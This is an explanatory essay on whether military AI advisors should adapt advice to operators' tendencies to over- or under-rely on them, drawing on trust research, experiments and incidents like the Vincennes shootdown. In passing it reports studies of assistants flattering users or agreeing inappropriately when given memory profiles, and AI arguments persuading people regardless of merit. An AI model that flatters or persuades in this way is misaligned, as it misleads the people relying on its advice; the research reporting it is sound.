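# Should AI advisors adapt to individual differences in how operators come to trust them?

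## What it means to rely on an AI advisor too much or too little

An AI advisor recommends a course of action, or supplies information relevant to one, and leaves the decision to a person. People differ in how they respond to such advice. Suppose two officers on a planning staff receive the same recommendation to send a supply convoy by the northern road. One accepts it at once, and the other dismisses it and works out a route by hand. Which officer did better depends on whether the northern road was the right choice and, if it was not, on what route the second officer chose instead.

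Suppose these are habits, so that the first officer accepts nearly everything the system recommends and the second accepts rather little. Both will make avoidable mistakes, but of opposite kinds. One proposed remedy, compensation, has the advisor estimate which way the operator (the person who receives the advice and either decides or passes a recommendation up the chain) leans, then change how it gives advice to offset the lean. Some psychologists link the lean to personality, or to the way a person forms close relationships. Judging these ideas requires a way to tell how much reliance is too much.

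### Two kinds of error

Reliance is the observable act of following advice. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. As rates, both are conditional probabilities, in which the bar reads "given that":

over-reliance = P(follow | advice wrong)

under-reliance = P(reject | advice right)

Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator follows, and underreliance is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects. An operator's overall rate of agreement with the advisor measures neither. Someone who agrees 80 times in 100 with an advisor that is right 80 times in 100 may have followed only the right recommendations, or may have agreed at random. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, criticizes several popular measures, including the accuracy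 of final decisions, for the same reason.

Both errors were known long before AI advisors, over-reliance as misuse and under-reliance as disuse. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

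Psychologists call the two general tendencies behind such cases algorithm aversion and automation bias. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the advice is better. Automation bias is over-relying on automated systems. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe people who rely on a system's recommendation instead of searching carefully, and who ignore information that contradicts it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) and omission errors (missing something important because the system did not flag it). The over-reliance rate above counts only commission errors, so it would leave out the mistake of an officer who overlooks an ambush because no warning appeared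 on the screen.

Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. The simplest method counts every wrong recommendation that the operator ends up agreeing with, even if the operator would have made the same mistake alone. In a stricter method, the operator decides first, sees the advice, and can then revise the decision. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this procedure. In *Adjust for Trust*, for instance, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) compute both rates only from cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. This isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which a busy headquarters may not allow.

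### Which error costs more

Take an invented example. Operators A and B each face the same 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. A follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. B follows 48 and 2. Assume that rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong answer, and that rejecting wrong advice leads to a right answer half the time. (This is what would happen with three possible courses of action if the operator, having ruled out the AI's choice, picked blindly between the other two.)

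| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 14/20 = 70% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 32/80 = 40% |
| Right answers if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases | 79 | 57 |
| Right answers if the AI is right in 40 of 100 cases | 47 | 51 |

With the good advisor, A gets 76 answers right by following right recommendations. A also rejects 6 wrong recommendations and answers correctly on half of them, for a total of 79. B gets 48 right by following and another 9 by rejecting 18 wrong recommendations, for a total of 57. B is much better at catching bad advice but still finishes 22 answers behind, because the advisor is right four times as often as it is wrong. If training or compensation could stop B from rejecting right advice, B would gain 32 right answers, compared with only 7 for A if A stopped following wrong advice.

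Now suppose the same AI faces a kind of case it handles badly and is right in only 40 of 100, while both operators follow right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before. A follows 38 of the 40 right recommendations and 42 of the 60 wrong ones, and scores 38 + 9 = 47. B follows 24 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, and scores 24 + 27 = 51. A now has more to gain, because ending A's over-reliance would add 21 points, while ending B's under-reliance would add 16. Which operator most needs correcting therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of cases in which it is right, A scores 15 + 80p and B scores 45 + 15p, and their scores are equal when p is about 0.46.

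The arithmetic treats every mistake as equally bad. If one wrongly approved strike is worse than a dozen missed opportunities, A becomes the greater worry even with a fairly accurate advisor. The arithmetic also holds each operator's rates fixed, but people use a system more when it is more reliable. They adjust imperfectly, though, and Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that they usually underestimate how reliable a system is.

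In the example, an operator who accepted all 100 of the good advisor's recommendations without reading them would score 80, one more than A. A high score with a good advisor is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, and it does little to predict what will happen when the advisor gets worse.

### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

Asking operators how much they trust the system is no substitute for counting, because trust is different from reliance. Most researchers have adopted Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Operators report trust, usually on a rating scale, while anyone with access to the log can observe reliance.

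Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the advisor's reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. A trust rating alone cannot measure calibration, because 8 out of 10 may be too high for one system and too low for another. Ventura and colleagues therefore measured calibration as the gap between people's judgments of an AI that assessed skin lesions and how well the AI had done on the cases they saw.

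Good calibration does not guarantee good reliance either. A third operator might know that the AI is right 80 percent of the time and therefore follow 80 percent of its recommendations, chosen without regard to their merits, which researchers call probability matching. In the example above, this yields 64 right answers from following and 2 from rejecting, or 66 in all, compared with 80 from blind acceptance. The operator lacks a sense of when the system is likely to fail. Lee and See call this specificity, meaning trust that attaches to a particular function or moment and not just to the system as a whole.

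Trust and reliance also diverge because other factors affect what people do. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. An operator may also rely on a system without trusting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on AI. For example, an officer with six other messages waiting may follow a recommendation they doubt.

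People can rely on an AI advisor much more than they say they would. In an experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. In one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four, and the students saw the correct answer every time. On the fifth question, 61 percent still switched to the chatbot's answer. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same group gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. Persuasion was easy in this experiment because the student had been unsure about the last question, and about 40 percent would have switched through guesswork alone. When a later experiment ended on a question that people had answered correctly and with confidence, the figure fell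 to 21 percent. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) similarly said they doubted AI's competence, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily anyway.

Trust in automation is generally only loosely related to use of it. Patton averaged the correlations between the two across published experiments and got .15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in use. This average is rough, because the individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71 and some came from as few as six people. The journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), adds that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation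 of .425 between scores on a trust questionnaire and following AI advice, which still leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

Trust still matters. Srinivasan and Thomason asked medical doctors to rate their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 diagnoses. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Trust may look much more important here than in Patton's average partly because these figures compare different moments, while Patton's average compares different people.

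### Traits, habits and moments

The officer who dismissed the convoy route may dislike relying on others for anything, may have got used to ignoring this system on routing questions, or may be reacting to a mistake the system made an hour ago. Each explanation calls for a different measurement.

A trait is a lasting disposition that a person carries across tasks. Two of the traits at issue come from attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their carers. Attachment anxiety is a tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance in relationships, and attachment avoidance is a tendency to dislike closeness and prefer self-reliance. Psychologists usually measure both in adults by questionnaire. An item for anxiety might read "I often worry that people close to me will leave", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The item is not about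 machines, so experiments must establish any connection with AI advice.

The Big Five are the standard dimensions of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and other negative feelings). Need for cognition is a narrower trait, how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. It plausibly matters when an operator can accept the screen's recommendation instead of thinking. All such measures are only relatively stable over time. Lee and See report that when people took a well-known questionnaire on trust in others twice, seven months apart, the two sets of scores correlated at .56.

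A task habit is a steady pattern of reliance on one advisor for one kind of work. The two rates for operators A and B describe task habits, and estimating them takes many cases with known answers. B's habit of rejecting route plans might not extend to weather forecasts from the same system. Momentary trust is how far the operator trusts the advisor right now, and it can change after a single conspicuous success or failure. Researchers measure it by repeatedly asking operators how much they trust the advisor, as Srinivasan and Thomason did.

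A high score at one level does not necessarily carry over to another. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators in a flight simulation. The aviators' general propensity to trust automation predicted the trust they reported after each trial. Neither propensity nor reported trust predicted how much they used the automation, though such a small sample could easily miss a moderate effect.

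An advisor that compensates for too much or too little reliance needs different information depending on whether it adapts to traits or to behaviour. Trait-based adaptation uses an estimate of the operator's personality or attachment style. Behaviour-based adaptation uses the operator's responses to earlier advice, or the trust they currently report. The two methods can lead to opposite adjustments for the same officer. For example, an officer with high attachment avoidance may accept everything a planning tool produces after a year of dependable results. A trait-based system might still predict that this officer rejects too much advice, and encouraging the officer to accept more would worsen the over-reliance.

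In a chain of command, advice passes through several people before a decision is made, so if one person relies too much on the AI, the next may mistake its advice for a colleague's considered judgment. The person who answers for the result may be a commander who never saw the AI's original recommendation.

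## The case for adapting advice to the individual operator

In the earlier example, operators A and B both did worse with the good advisor than the advisor would have done alone. Supporters of adaptation argue that an advisor that treats A and B alike will struggle to close this kind of gap, because A needs a reason to doubt the advice and B needs a reason to consider it.

### Why one form of advice may not suit everyone

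The gap also appears in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone. The same researchers found this pattern with mostly older systems in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). In that study, combining the two lowered performance when the AI was stronger than the person and raised it when the person was stronger.

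Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, attribute such shortfalls to giving everyone a fixed type of assistance. The averages don't show whether they are right, because a better fixed type might also close the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers and that results were better when person and AI divided the work, and both changes can be made without knowing anything about the individual.

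The argument therefore also requires that different people benefit from different forms of help. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of two radiologists, one of whom may read a chest X-ray better with a model's prediction and the other after seeing what senior colleagues suggest. These radiologists differ in expertise, but differences in reliance may matter in a similar way. According to Swaroop and colleagues, people who often over-rely are better off not seeing a wrong recommendation, while people who rarely over-rely can benefit from one, because they check it, see that it is wrong and reach the right answer sooner.

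A safeguard against over-reliance can suit some people and fail others. One such safeguard is to show advice only on request. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that people low in need for cognition seldom requested advice, so this safeguard would leave them with little of it.

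Supporters doubt that operators would notice the problem, though those who did might correct themselves. When Jones and colleagues ran their chatbot experiment without revealing the correct answers, a chatbot that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48 percent of the time. One that had always been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time, which the researchers count as no real difference. Military staffs may wait months to learn whether an assessment was right, if they ever do. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the people who over-relied most reported less effort and less pressure than the others and rated themselves no less competent, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

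People also misjudge how they use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares people's accounts of how they use chatbots for personal questions with their chat logs. Having the AI make a decision ranked third among the uses they reported but first in the logs. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI for simple tasks more often than people predicted. These results are about how much people use AI, not whether they follow bad advice, so they support the premise only indirectly.

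The last premise is that a single uncorrected error can be grave. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes both incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, include Army and Navy air defence incidents among their case studies and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. Critics were still raising this worry at a September hearing in Washington, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. High stakes make an effective correction more valuable, but they also increase the harm done if it misfires.

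### Assistants that already adjust to their users

A newer argument holds that uniform advice is already disappearing. Many conversational assistants store notes about a user and add them to later requests, which changes the answers and often makes them more pleasing to the user. On this view, advisors will adjust to their users regardless, and designers can only choose the purpose of the adjustment.

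The evidence that assistants drift towards agreement is fairly good. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models questions from invented users whose claims often called for correction. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 points, and it rose as much on high-stakes questions as on medium-stakes ones. A profile of a different person made little difference. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with users who seemed closed to disagreement 34 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for users who seemed open to it.

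Results from real users are similar but less consistent. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 US college students, then generated personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

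Memory can also help, because it passes on the user's beliefs whether they are right or wrong. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that a simulated user had discussed with an assistant earlier. When the user had been right about a moral question, memory led models to correct 72 to 87 percent of their mistakes. When the user had been wrong, one memory system led GPT-5.2 to abandon a correct answer for the user's wrong one 41 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent when the model saw the whole earlier conversation. On science questions, those rates were only 3.5 and 1.1 percent.

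For a military advisor, though, a third choice is to leave the memory out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding user profiles when a task calls for factual correction. The drift towards pleasing the operator is a good reason to control what an advisor knows about them, but a weaker reason to use that knowledge to compensate.

### Three versions of the proposal

Researchers have built advisors that adapt to a trait, to measured over-reliance and to trust at the moment.

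Buçinca and colleagues built a system that adapts AI assistance to a trait, need for cognition. They had 142 people choose exercise programmes for fictitious patients while the form of AI assistance varied at random. An algorithm then learned from these records which form to offer, based on the person's need for cognition and other factors such as the AI's uncertainty. In a statement from Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca describes the goal as AI that "optimizes for how the human processes its advice". An attachment-based advisor could work the same way, using a score for attachment anxiety or avoidance instead of need for cognition. A questionnaire could provide this score before the operator makes any decisions.

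Swaroop and colleagues adapted an AI advisor to each participant's measured over-reliance. Participants played doctors treating alien patients, each presented as a logic puzzle, under a 20-minute time limit. The researchers included two easy probe questions on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong, and used the answers to classify each participant as an over-relier or not. Over-reliers then saw the AI's recommendation only when the AI was certain, while everyone else saw a recommendation on every puzzle.

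This design rests on the generous assumption that the AI is uncertain exactly when its recommendation is wrong, so withholding uncertain advice never denied anyone a right answer. A real advisor is sometimes confident when wrong and uncertain when right. The design also has no category for sceptics. Someone who rejects the advice on both probe questions may be judging well or rejecting everything, and an advisor can tell which only by also looking at how that person responds when its advice is right.

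Srinivasan and Thomason adapted an advisor to each person's latest rating of their trust in it, out of 10. When the rating was below 5, the advisor added an explanation supporting its next recommendation. When the rating was above 8, it added reasons the recommendation might be wrong or, in another experiment, made the person wait ten seconds before deciding. They object to Bhatt and colleagues' approach of learning a person's habits from earlier cases, because experience with an advisor changes people's trust and therefore their habits. Their method needs no personality test or planted errors, but operators must keep reporting their trust honestly.

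### What an advisor can change

The versions draw on a common stock of adjustments:

| Feature | What the operator gets | Error it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The recommendation only after giving a first answer | Over-reliance |
| Explanation alone | Relevant reasoning, but no recommendation | Over-reliance |
| Counter-explanation | The recommendation, with reasons it may be wrong | Over-reliance |
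| Forced pause | The recommendation, with a delay before deciding | Over-reliance |
| Advice on request | Nothing unless the operator asks | Over-reliance |
| Withholding | No advice on this case | Over-reliance |
| Supporting explanation | The recommendation, with reasons it may be right | Under-reliance |
| Tailored argument | Reasons framed around the operator's own values or circumstances | Under-reliance |

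Most of these methods make the operator do more of the thinking. For example, an operator who gets only an explanation still has to work out a decision from it. The two methods that target under-reliance make a stronger case for the advisor's answer.

### One aircraft, two operators

Suppose an air defence advisor classifies an unidentified aircraft approaching a base as hostile, with 65 percent confidence. The aircraft is descending and has not answered radio calls, but its course runs close to a civilian air route. One officer tends to accept the advisor's classifications, and another tends to dismiss them. Each version might handle them as follows:

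| Version | Trusting operator | Sceptical operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trait-based | Has low need for cognition, so sees the evidence on both sides but no classification | Has high attachment avoidance, so sees "hostile" with supporting evidence to check alone |
| Measured over-reliance | Accepted two wrong classifications in training, so sees only the radar track, because the advisor is unsure | Rejected both wrong classifications, so sees "hostile" at once |
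| Momentary trust | Last reported trust of 9, so sees "hostile" with a note about the civilian route, then waits ten seconds | Last reported trust of 3, so sees "hostile" with the descent and the radio silence as reasons |

The version based on over-reliance makes no adjustment for the sceptic. In every version, the advisor chooses the display without knowing whether the aircraft is hostile. If the aircraft is an airliner, the sceptic was right to dismiss the classification, and showing the sceptic more reasons to believe it makes a disaster more likely.

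### Why the two corrections are not symmetrical

Slowing a trusting operator down encourages more thought without pushing towards any particular answer. The operator may still accept the recommendation, and if the advisor has misjudged someone who was already careful, that person usually loses only a little time. Even a short delay can matter a great deal when an aircraft is approaching, and a counter-explanation or a withheld recommendation does affect the decision. But all these measures reduce the advisor's influence over the operator, whereas persuading a sceptic increases it and removes the sceptic's doubt as a check when the advisor is wrong.

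The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov acted as a check on a faulty warning system. In 1983, the computerized system reported a US missile launch, and Petrov, correctly believing the alarm was false, chose not to alert his superiors (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). A system designed to win over sceptics would have given him more reasons to believe the alarm.

Delay alone may not make a sceptical operator rely more on the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a forced pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, they showed a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, which was untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning, and it did not reduce under-reliance. One delay came after the recommendation and the other before it, so timing may also explain the different results. Explanations supporting the AI's recommendation did reduce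 under-reliance.

An argument can persuade people regardless of its merit. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The experimenters assigned the AI's ranking in advance, so it was no better than the alternatives. When the AI framed its arguments around a person's circumstances and values, 59 percent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35 percent when it did not. This framing did not detectably change people's ratings of the AI's correctness and trustworthiness, though they reported feeling more influenced. People who began furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest towards it, perhaps partly because they had more room to move, yet they judged its advice less correct.

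An advisor rewarded for winning over sceptics might also learn bad habits such as flattery, which was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Supporters therefore face a trade-off. When the AI is good, the riskier correction also offers the larger benefit, as the example of A and B showed. A supporter could reply that showing B evidence that B can check is different from pressing B to agree, but this is true only if B has the time and means to check it.

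### What the case must establish

The proposal has to meet four conditions:

- Prediction: whatever the advisor measures, whether a trait, past behaviour or reported trust, must say something about how the operator will treat the next recommendation.
- Detection: the advisor must be able to measure it in the particular operator, accurately and early enough to be useful, without confusing a sceptic with a good judge.
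- Benefit: decisions must improve compared with the best single form of advice for everyone. Beating a poor standard design would not be enough, and neither would making operators agree more.
- Legitimacy: operators and their commanders must have good reason to accept an advisor that treats people differently and, with sceptics, tries to change their minds.

If personality turns out to be a poor predictor of reliance, there is no basis for adapting advice to an operator's traits, but an advisor could still adapt to the operator's record or reported trust. Legitimacy is a separate question, because it might be wrong for a military to use even an advisor that assesses its operators perfectly and improves their decisions.

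## The case for the same advice to everyone and better-trained operators

Critics of compensation can accept that operators A and B need different help but still object to changing the advice. They would have the advisor give every operator the same recommendation in the same form, and would deal with over-reliance and under-reliance through training, selection and procedure, as armed forces do with most other weaknesses in their staff.

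### One record of what the advisor recommended

In the example of the unidentified aircraft, the trait-based advisor showed one officer the evidence without a classification and showed the other the word "hostile" with supporting evidence. Suppose the second officer recommends firing and the aircraft turns out to be an airliner. If the advisor gives everyone the same advice, investigators can show the same display to ten other qualified officers and ask what they would have done. If nine would have held fire, the officer probably judged badly, but if nine would have fired, the fault more likely lies in the display, the training or the rules of engagement.

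With adapted advice, most of the ten would have seen a different display had they been on duty, so their answers are weaker evidence of what a reasonable officer would have done. The officer could also argue, with some justification, that the advisor had classed them as too sceptical and recommended "hostile" more strongly than it would have to a colleague. Some of the responsibility would then fall on whoever designed that way of classifying officers or approved its use.

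Supporters of adaptive advisors can answer part of this by keeping a log. If the advisor stores each display, its estimate of the operator and its software version, investigators can replay what the officer saw. But a log doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between an officer and a system designed to change the officer's mind. A uniform display also influences officers, but commanders have only one display to examine and can approve it in advance.

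Uniform advice is also easier to test. If an advisor can present a recommendation in three ways, and each of four people in a chain might get any of them, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, some of which might first occur in combat.

### Officers who can replace one another

Military staffs work in shifts, and officers fall ill, move to other posts and die. A replacement has to take over a console quickly and understand what the previous officer was looking at. This is simple if the advisor shows everyone the same thing. If it adapts to each officer, the replacement may inherit a display meant for the previous officer, or see the recommendation change at the handover even though nothing about the aircraft has changed.

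Colleagues also discuss the advice they receive. If one officer sees "hostile" and another sees "hostile" with reasons for doubt, they may conclude that the system has changed its assessment or that the advice came from two independent sources.

People already compensate for each other's habits. A commander who has worked with an analyst for a year may know that the analyst approves most things with little scrutiny, and check their reports more carefully. If the advisor starts correcting the same habit without the commander's knowledge, the commander will still be adjusting for a weakness that has shrunk, and the two corrections together may be too strong.

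Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue in *Trust in AI*, a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, that the hardest part of building trust in military AI is changing the institution around it. They want commanders who understand AI systems well enough to challenge them as well as work with them, and they recommend new approaches to training, career management and headquarters structure. The report draws on earlier work by QinetiQ, a defence company with a commercial interest in military adoption of AI. It supports only half of the critics' position, because an armed force could improve its training and still adapt advice to individuals.

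### What went warning by warning aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the crew dismissed a correct finding by Aegis, the ship's combat system, that Flight 655 was civilian.

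The official inquiry does not support that account. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, and the crew had to make that judgment. The system's radar accurately showed the airliner climbing, and the system received the airliner's transponder signal. But an operator also picked up a military signal, possibly from another aircraft at the same airfield, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. As it came closer, another crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending, as if to attack.

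The investigators could not fully explain the false reports of a descent. Medical experts suggested that stress had led the man to perceive what he expected. Cox (2018), a US Navy historian, gives a more mundane cause in *The Fog of War*. The captain asked about the airliner by its track number, but the computer had since given the airliner a different number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet, which really was descending. The answer he received correctly described the jet. On this account, the crew overlooked good data partly because the system had made it easy to confuse two aircraft. This is a different failure from rejecting a good recommendation, which Aegis had not made.

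The disaster is a better example of errors passing along a chain. The captain was busy with a gun battle against small boats and relied on an officer beside him for information about aircraft. This officer passed on reports that the aircraft was descending. He did not check his own console, which would have shown it climbing. He later said of the crew members who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." A nearby frigate might have provided an independent check. Cox writes that its captain had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

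Senior commanders disagreed about how much the false report mattered. The general in charge of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it had been decisive, given how little time the captain had.

Critics of compensation can cite both the inquiry and its remedies. Investigators used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what operators did at their consoles and what information was available to them. The proposed remedies applied to whoever held the job: a stronger air-defence position, confirmation of important reports before firing, and a large screen that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon also planned psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. An automatic alert when a spoken report contradicts the radar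 would also help any crew, without requiring an estimate of anyone's personality.

The case also shows the limits of a good record, because nobody faced disciplinary action even though the investigators knew almost second by second what had happened.

### How an error gets through two people

An invented chain of two people makes the problem easier to measure. An advisor sends recommendations to an analyst, who passes some of them to a commander. The advice is wrong in 20 percent of cases. The analyst passes on 60 percent of the wrong recommendations, and the commander, who checks each one afresh, approves 50 percent of those. The share of all cases that end with the commander approving a wrong recommendation is

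0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

Now suppose the commander takes the analyst's endorsement as a sign that someone has already checked the recommendation, and so approves 80 percent of the wrong recommendations that arrive. The share rises to 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 9.6 percent, although neither the advisor nor the analyst has got worse. If compensation then cuts the analyst's over-reliance from 60 to 30 percent, the share falls to 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 4.8 percent.

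| Analyst | Commander | Wrong recommendations approved per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 60% of errors | Checks afresh, approves 50% | 60 |
| Passes 60% of errors | Defers to analyst, approves 80% | 96 |
| With compensation, passes 30% | Defers to analyst, approves 80% | 48 |
| With compensation, passes 30% | Checks afresh, approves 50% | 30 |

A critic of compensation would try to reduce the commander's deference instead. A rule requiring the commander to look at the evidence before seeing the analyst's opinion might bring the commander back to 50 percent, and the total back to 60 cases in 1,000. With these numbers, compensation does better than the rule. It is also fairly robust. Even if the commander noticed the analyst had become more careful and began approving everything, the total would rise only to 60, the same as under the rule.

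The comparison leaves out the advice that is right. In 1,000 cases, 800 recommendations are right, and compensation that makes the analyst more suspicious may lead the analyst to reject some of them. Compensation prevents 48 approvals of wrong advice. If it also caused the analyst to reject 48 more right recommendations, or 6 percent of them, and the commander would have approved them all, the number of mistakes would not change. Training that teaches suspicion, or a commander who checks more, may also lead to more rejections of right advice. Whichever method an armed force chooses, it has to measure both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, at each stage and in the final decision.

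### Whether military training is associated with better reliance

The most direct evidence for training comes from the experiment by Kahn and colleagues at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course to take a survey, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States, who had taken the same survey in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

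Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer, but in some they received no advice. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the survey described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The researchers randomized all this, along with whether the advice was right.

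The researchers measured over-reliance in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent and 15.0 to 21.3 percent, do not overlap.

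Cadets also responded more to information about quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had undergone extensive testing as when it had not, and it made little difference whether the source was human or AI. In the comparison group, neither testing nor the type of source made a significant difference. The cadets were keener on AI than the public in some ways; for example, more of them found it exciting. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

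The results are much less informative about under-reliance. The researchers report almost equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These are percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was wrong, and they seem to count everyone who kept their answer when the advice was right. Someone whose first answer was already correct had no reason to change it, so the figures can't show how often people rejected help they needed.

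The experiment also does not establish that training caused the lower over-reliance. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. They took the survey three years later than the public, after a period in which many people had gained experience with AI. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of aircraft during practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The adjustment for practice scores may not fully remove this advantage.

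Within each group, the researchers found no significant relationship between how often people followed wrong advice and their knowledge of AI, experience with it or attitudes to it. If education about AI explained the result, people with more knowledge and experience should have followed wrong advice less often. Something else about cadets may matter more, such as practice at making consequential decisions or taking a military task seriously. The cadets were also answering a survey, and officers in a headquarters under attack may behave differently.

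### How much training, and what kind

The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries did the aircraft task. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

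Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the pattern is causal, a short introductory course could move some officers from the bottom of the curve to its peak, making them more inclined to follow AI. A curve that rises and then falls might also explain why the West Point analysis, which looked for a straight-line relationship, found none.

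These percentages combine responses to right and wrong advice, so changing answers more often is not necessarily worse. Whether people changed their answers in the right cases is a better measure. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential changes that were corrections rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. Training should produce this kind of improvement, but here too people had acquired their background on their own, and those who seek out knowledge of AI may differ in other ways.

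Skill at the task itself may matter as much. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. An officer who can identify aircraft unaided needs advice less and is better able to notice when it is wrong. Critics of compensation could reasonably argue for spending more of the training budget on teaching operators the job than on teaching them the psychology of using AI.

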